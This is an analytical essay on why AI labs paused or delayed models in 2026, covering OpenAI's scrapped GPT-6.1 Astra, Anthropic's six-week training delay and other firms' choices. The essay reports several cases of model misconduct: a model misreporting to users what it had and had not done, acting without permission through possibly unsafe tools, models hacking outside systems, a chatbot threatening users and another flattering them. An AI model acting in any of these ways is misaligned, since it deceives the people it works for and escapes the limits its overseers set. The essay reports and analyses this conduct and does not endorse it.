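OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped the release on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might have been unsafe.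 OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Meanwhile, in late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship model for about a month longer than planned. By then OpenAI had moved ahead of Google's newest model again.

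Customers would have noticed both faults OpenAI described. A business that asks a model to update its accounts does not want it to invent the results or log in to systems without permission. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore partly quality control, and a company that cared only about sales might have done the same. The August pause is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down for safety, because few customers would have refused to buy Astra for being too good at hacking, but OpenAI paused only after a very public failure.

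*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The delay did not follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend it if necessary.

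Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has delayed one training run but not the rest of its research, so its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and may start in January with a better plan than they had in November.

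The same group expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, AI that can fully automate that research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later.

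These delays are small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic could stop all research for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks, although each week of delay now gives up more progress than it once did.

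The delay may not cost Anthropic much money either. At the earlier illustrative figure of $560 million a month in forgone sales, releasing the next model six weeks late would cost about $770 million, or 0.05% of the company's $1.5 trillion value when it went public. Owners who cared only about the value of their shares should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of losing the whole company by at least 0.05 percentage points. The cost would be much higher if customers left for a rival and did not come back.

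Some commenters on a forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), doubted that the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end around when the new Congress took office. A third commenter replied that if Anthropic were lying, an employee would probably expose it. None of them had inside information, but the first suspicion is reasonable because outsiders cannot see the schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed.

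### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google released the model on 18 November, its fourth in seven weeks. The number of releases is weak evidence that Google was racing, because a company can build several models from one training run and reuse much of the testing. Google had also opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first, which might have been because of caution or a shortage of chips. Prompt safety reports would also tell us little about how much Google values safety, since California now requires them.

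Google has delayed leading models before, including LaMDA and Gemini Ultra. It announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and released it two months later, saying it needed the time for safety checks, including attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave. GPT-4 had been on sale since March, so the delay hurt Google commercially. However, *The Information* had reported that Gemini struggled with some non-English questions, and Google may have needed the time to fix that too.

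Both kinds of company have made similar decisions about particular products:

| Decision | Diversified company | Pure-play lab |
|---|---|---|
| Held back a tool that could imitate voices, citing misuse | Meta, Voicebox, 2023 | OpenAI, Voice Engine, 2024 |
| Postponed a model for more safety tests | Google, Gemini Ultra, about two months, 2023–24 | OpenAI, a model for public download, about three weeks, 2025 |
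| Withdrew something after embarrassing results | Google, pictures of people in Gemini, about six months, 2024 | OpenAI, a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, 2025 |

One of the longest delays was to Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen so that AI can search them. In June 2024, days before the planned launch, Microsoft postponed it after security researchers showed that an intruder could easily read the saved data. The company redesigned the feature and did not release it widely until April 2025.

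Recall fits the theory about shared reputations well. It was part of Windows, so a scandal could have made businesses distrust a product that Microsoft had sold them for decades. In the earlier notation, f was unusually large. Microsoft was less careful with its Bing chatbot, where it had less to lose. It released the chatbot quickly in February 2023 and restricted the length of conversations within days, after the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for another.

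xAI acted late as well. During the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, the company first limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, then blocked some kinds of edits after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok. The first of those measures turned the feature into a reason to subscribe.

Most of these decisions concern features that people could already see or were about to use, so they are not closely comparable to OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's November delay, which affected training. A diversified company could have delayed a training run in 2026 without announcing it.

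### Agreeing to slow down if others do

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Neither offered to stop alone, so their answers are little evidence of how either company would behave if its rivals kept going. A developer that wanted to race could give the same answer, confident that its competitors would never all agree to pause.

OpenAI later took a similar position. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. Altman had promised in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime," and the pause was evidence that it sometimes would.

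Companies of both kinds signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Basu lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though President Trump called it "morally binding."

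Signing the accord required very little of the companies. None had to delay a model, and a company that had done almost no safety work could sign as easily as one that had done a lot. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for rules that would slow them down more. On the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous models. He also suggested that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this wait would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months, four times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

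OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each agreed threshold, but OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company said its own pause had hurt its competitive position and that a lab that held back alone could fall behind.

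These proposals may reflect a sincere wish for caution. They also suit a lab that has already slowed down, because a common rule would impose delays on its rivals, some of which it has already accepted itself.

### Beliefs, charters and staff

A company's decisions might instead be explained by its founders' beliefs. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he helped to found Anthropic, and his beliefs may explain why the company considers pausing or delaying its work at all. But he held much the same views in February, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, as in November, when it delayed a training run. Unless the danger had come to seem much closer by November, his beliefs cannot explain why the company decided differently.

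Strong beliefs about safety do not always slow a company down. In March 2023, Elon Musk incorporated xAI and signed an open letter that asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months.

Corporate charters have the same weakness as an explanation, because they did not change between the decisions. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation throughout 2026, and so was OpenAI, which took that form in October 2025 under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Such a charter lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance the two. Directors of an ordinary company like Alphabet can also delay a product if they think releasing it could harm the business. A public benefit charter probably matters most when a delay would be good for the public but bad for shareholders, and it isn't clear that any of the 2026 delays were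 bad for shareholders.

Pressure from employees is more promising because it grew during the year. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted AI development to slow down. Researchers at OpenAI also raised the concerns that led the company to drop GPT-6.1 Astra.

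The hacking incident seems to have made managers more willing to listen to people who had been worried for some time. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs had found the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought. Employees' objections are not enough on their own, since OpenAI's executives had apparently ignored earlier warnings. The September resignations cannot have caused the August pause, because they came after it.

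Labs compete for the same small group of researchers, which gives those employees some power. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could also work on a diversified company like Google, because it hires from the same group. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its employees objected.

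### Money, politics and the state of the race

Investors seem to have influenced the two labs differently. In September Altman said OpenAI would postpone its flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions," which suggests he thought public shareholders might make those decisions harder. Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it still needed to impress investors. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had just raised $93.5 billion. The timing may be a coincidence, but a lab that has just raised that much has less to lose by disappointing investors than one that is about to ask them for money.

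A shortage of chips may have made it easier for OpenAI to give up GPT-6.1 Astra. By 11 September, demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui. A lab that cannot serve all its customers gains less from releasing another popular model. However, nobody at OpenAI gave this as a reason.

Politicians were also pressing the companies to slow down. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders publicised a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that asked them to pause and threatened Senate action if they did not. TechSpot wondered how much the threat had influenced OpenAI's announcement on 18 August. The threat cannot have prompted OpenAI's initial slowing of work on Astra, which had begun by 7 August. Anthropic received the same letter and did not pause.

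A company's place in the race explains Anthropic's behaviour fairly well. Its February policy allowed for a delay only if it was in the lead. By November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, and OpenAI had lost time that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by waiting. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post added that Chinese developers seemed to be falling further behind. In the race models, too, a leader with a comfortable margin can put more into safety. But a lead of a few weeks is a small margin, and OpenAI paused in August even though Anthropic was close behind it.

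Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders cannot see. The same description would fit OpenAI in 2026, and Google and Microsoft in earlier years.

Outsiders also see more of what the two labs do. A single-product lab that misses a launch has to explain the delay to customers, reporters and investors who are waiting for the product, while Alphabet can drop a model and still report a good quarter. Suppose OpenAI and Google each held back four models in a year for safety reasons, but OpenAI disclosed three of those decisions and Google disclosed one. OpenAI would look three times as cautious, although both companies had held back the same number of models.

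Announcing a delay may also help a company attract researchers, reassure business customers and persuade lawmakers to restrain rivals. These benefits are useful to a diversified company too, but they matter more to a lab whose whole reputation rests on its models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If every developer had to file such a document, including when it decided to stop a run, Google's unannounced delays could be counted along with OpenAI's announced ones.
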